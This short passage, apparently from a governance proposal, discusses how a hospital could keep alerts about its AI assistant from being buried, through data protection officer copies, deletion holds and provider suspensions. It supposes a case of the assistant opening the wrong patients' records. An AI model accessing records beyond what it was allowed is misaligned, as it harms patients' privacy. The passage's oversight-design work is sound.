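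A more common problem is likely to be an otherwise honest customer that wants to avoid embarrassment. If an alert showed that the hospital's own assistant had been opening the wrong patients' records, the manager who bought the assistant would have a reason to close the case quickly. The hospital can reduce this risk by sending a copy of every alert to its data protection officer, whom the GDPR protects from instructions about how to do the job. An open case should automatically stop the 30-day deletion of the conversations concerned, and only the officer should be able to resume deletion. The provider could help by suspending customers who leave serious alerts unanswered. To do this, it would only need to know that a case is still open.
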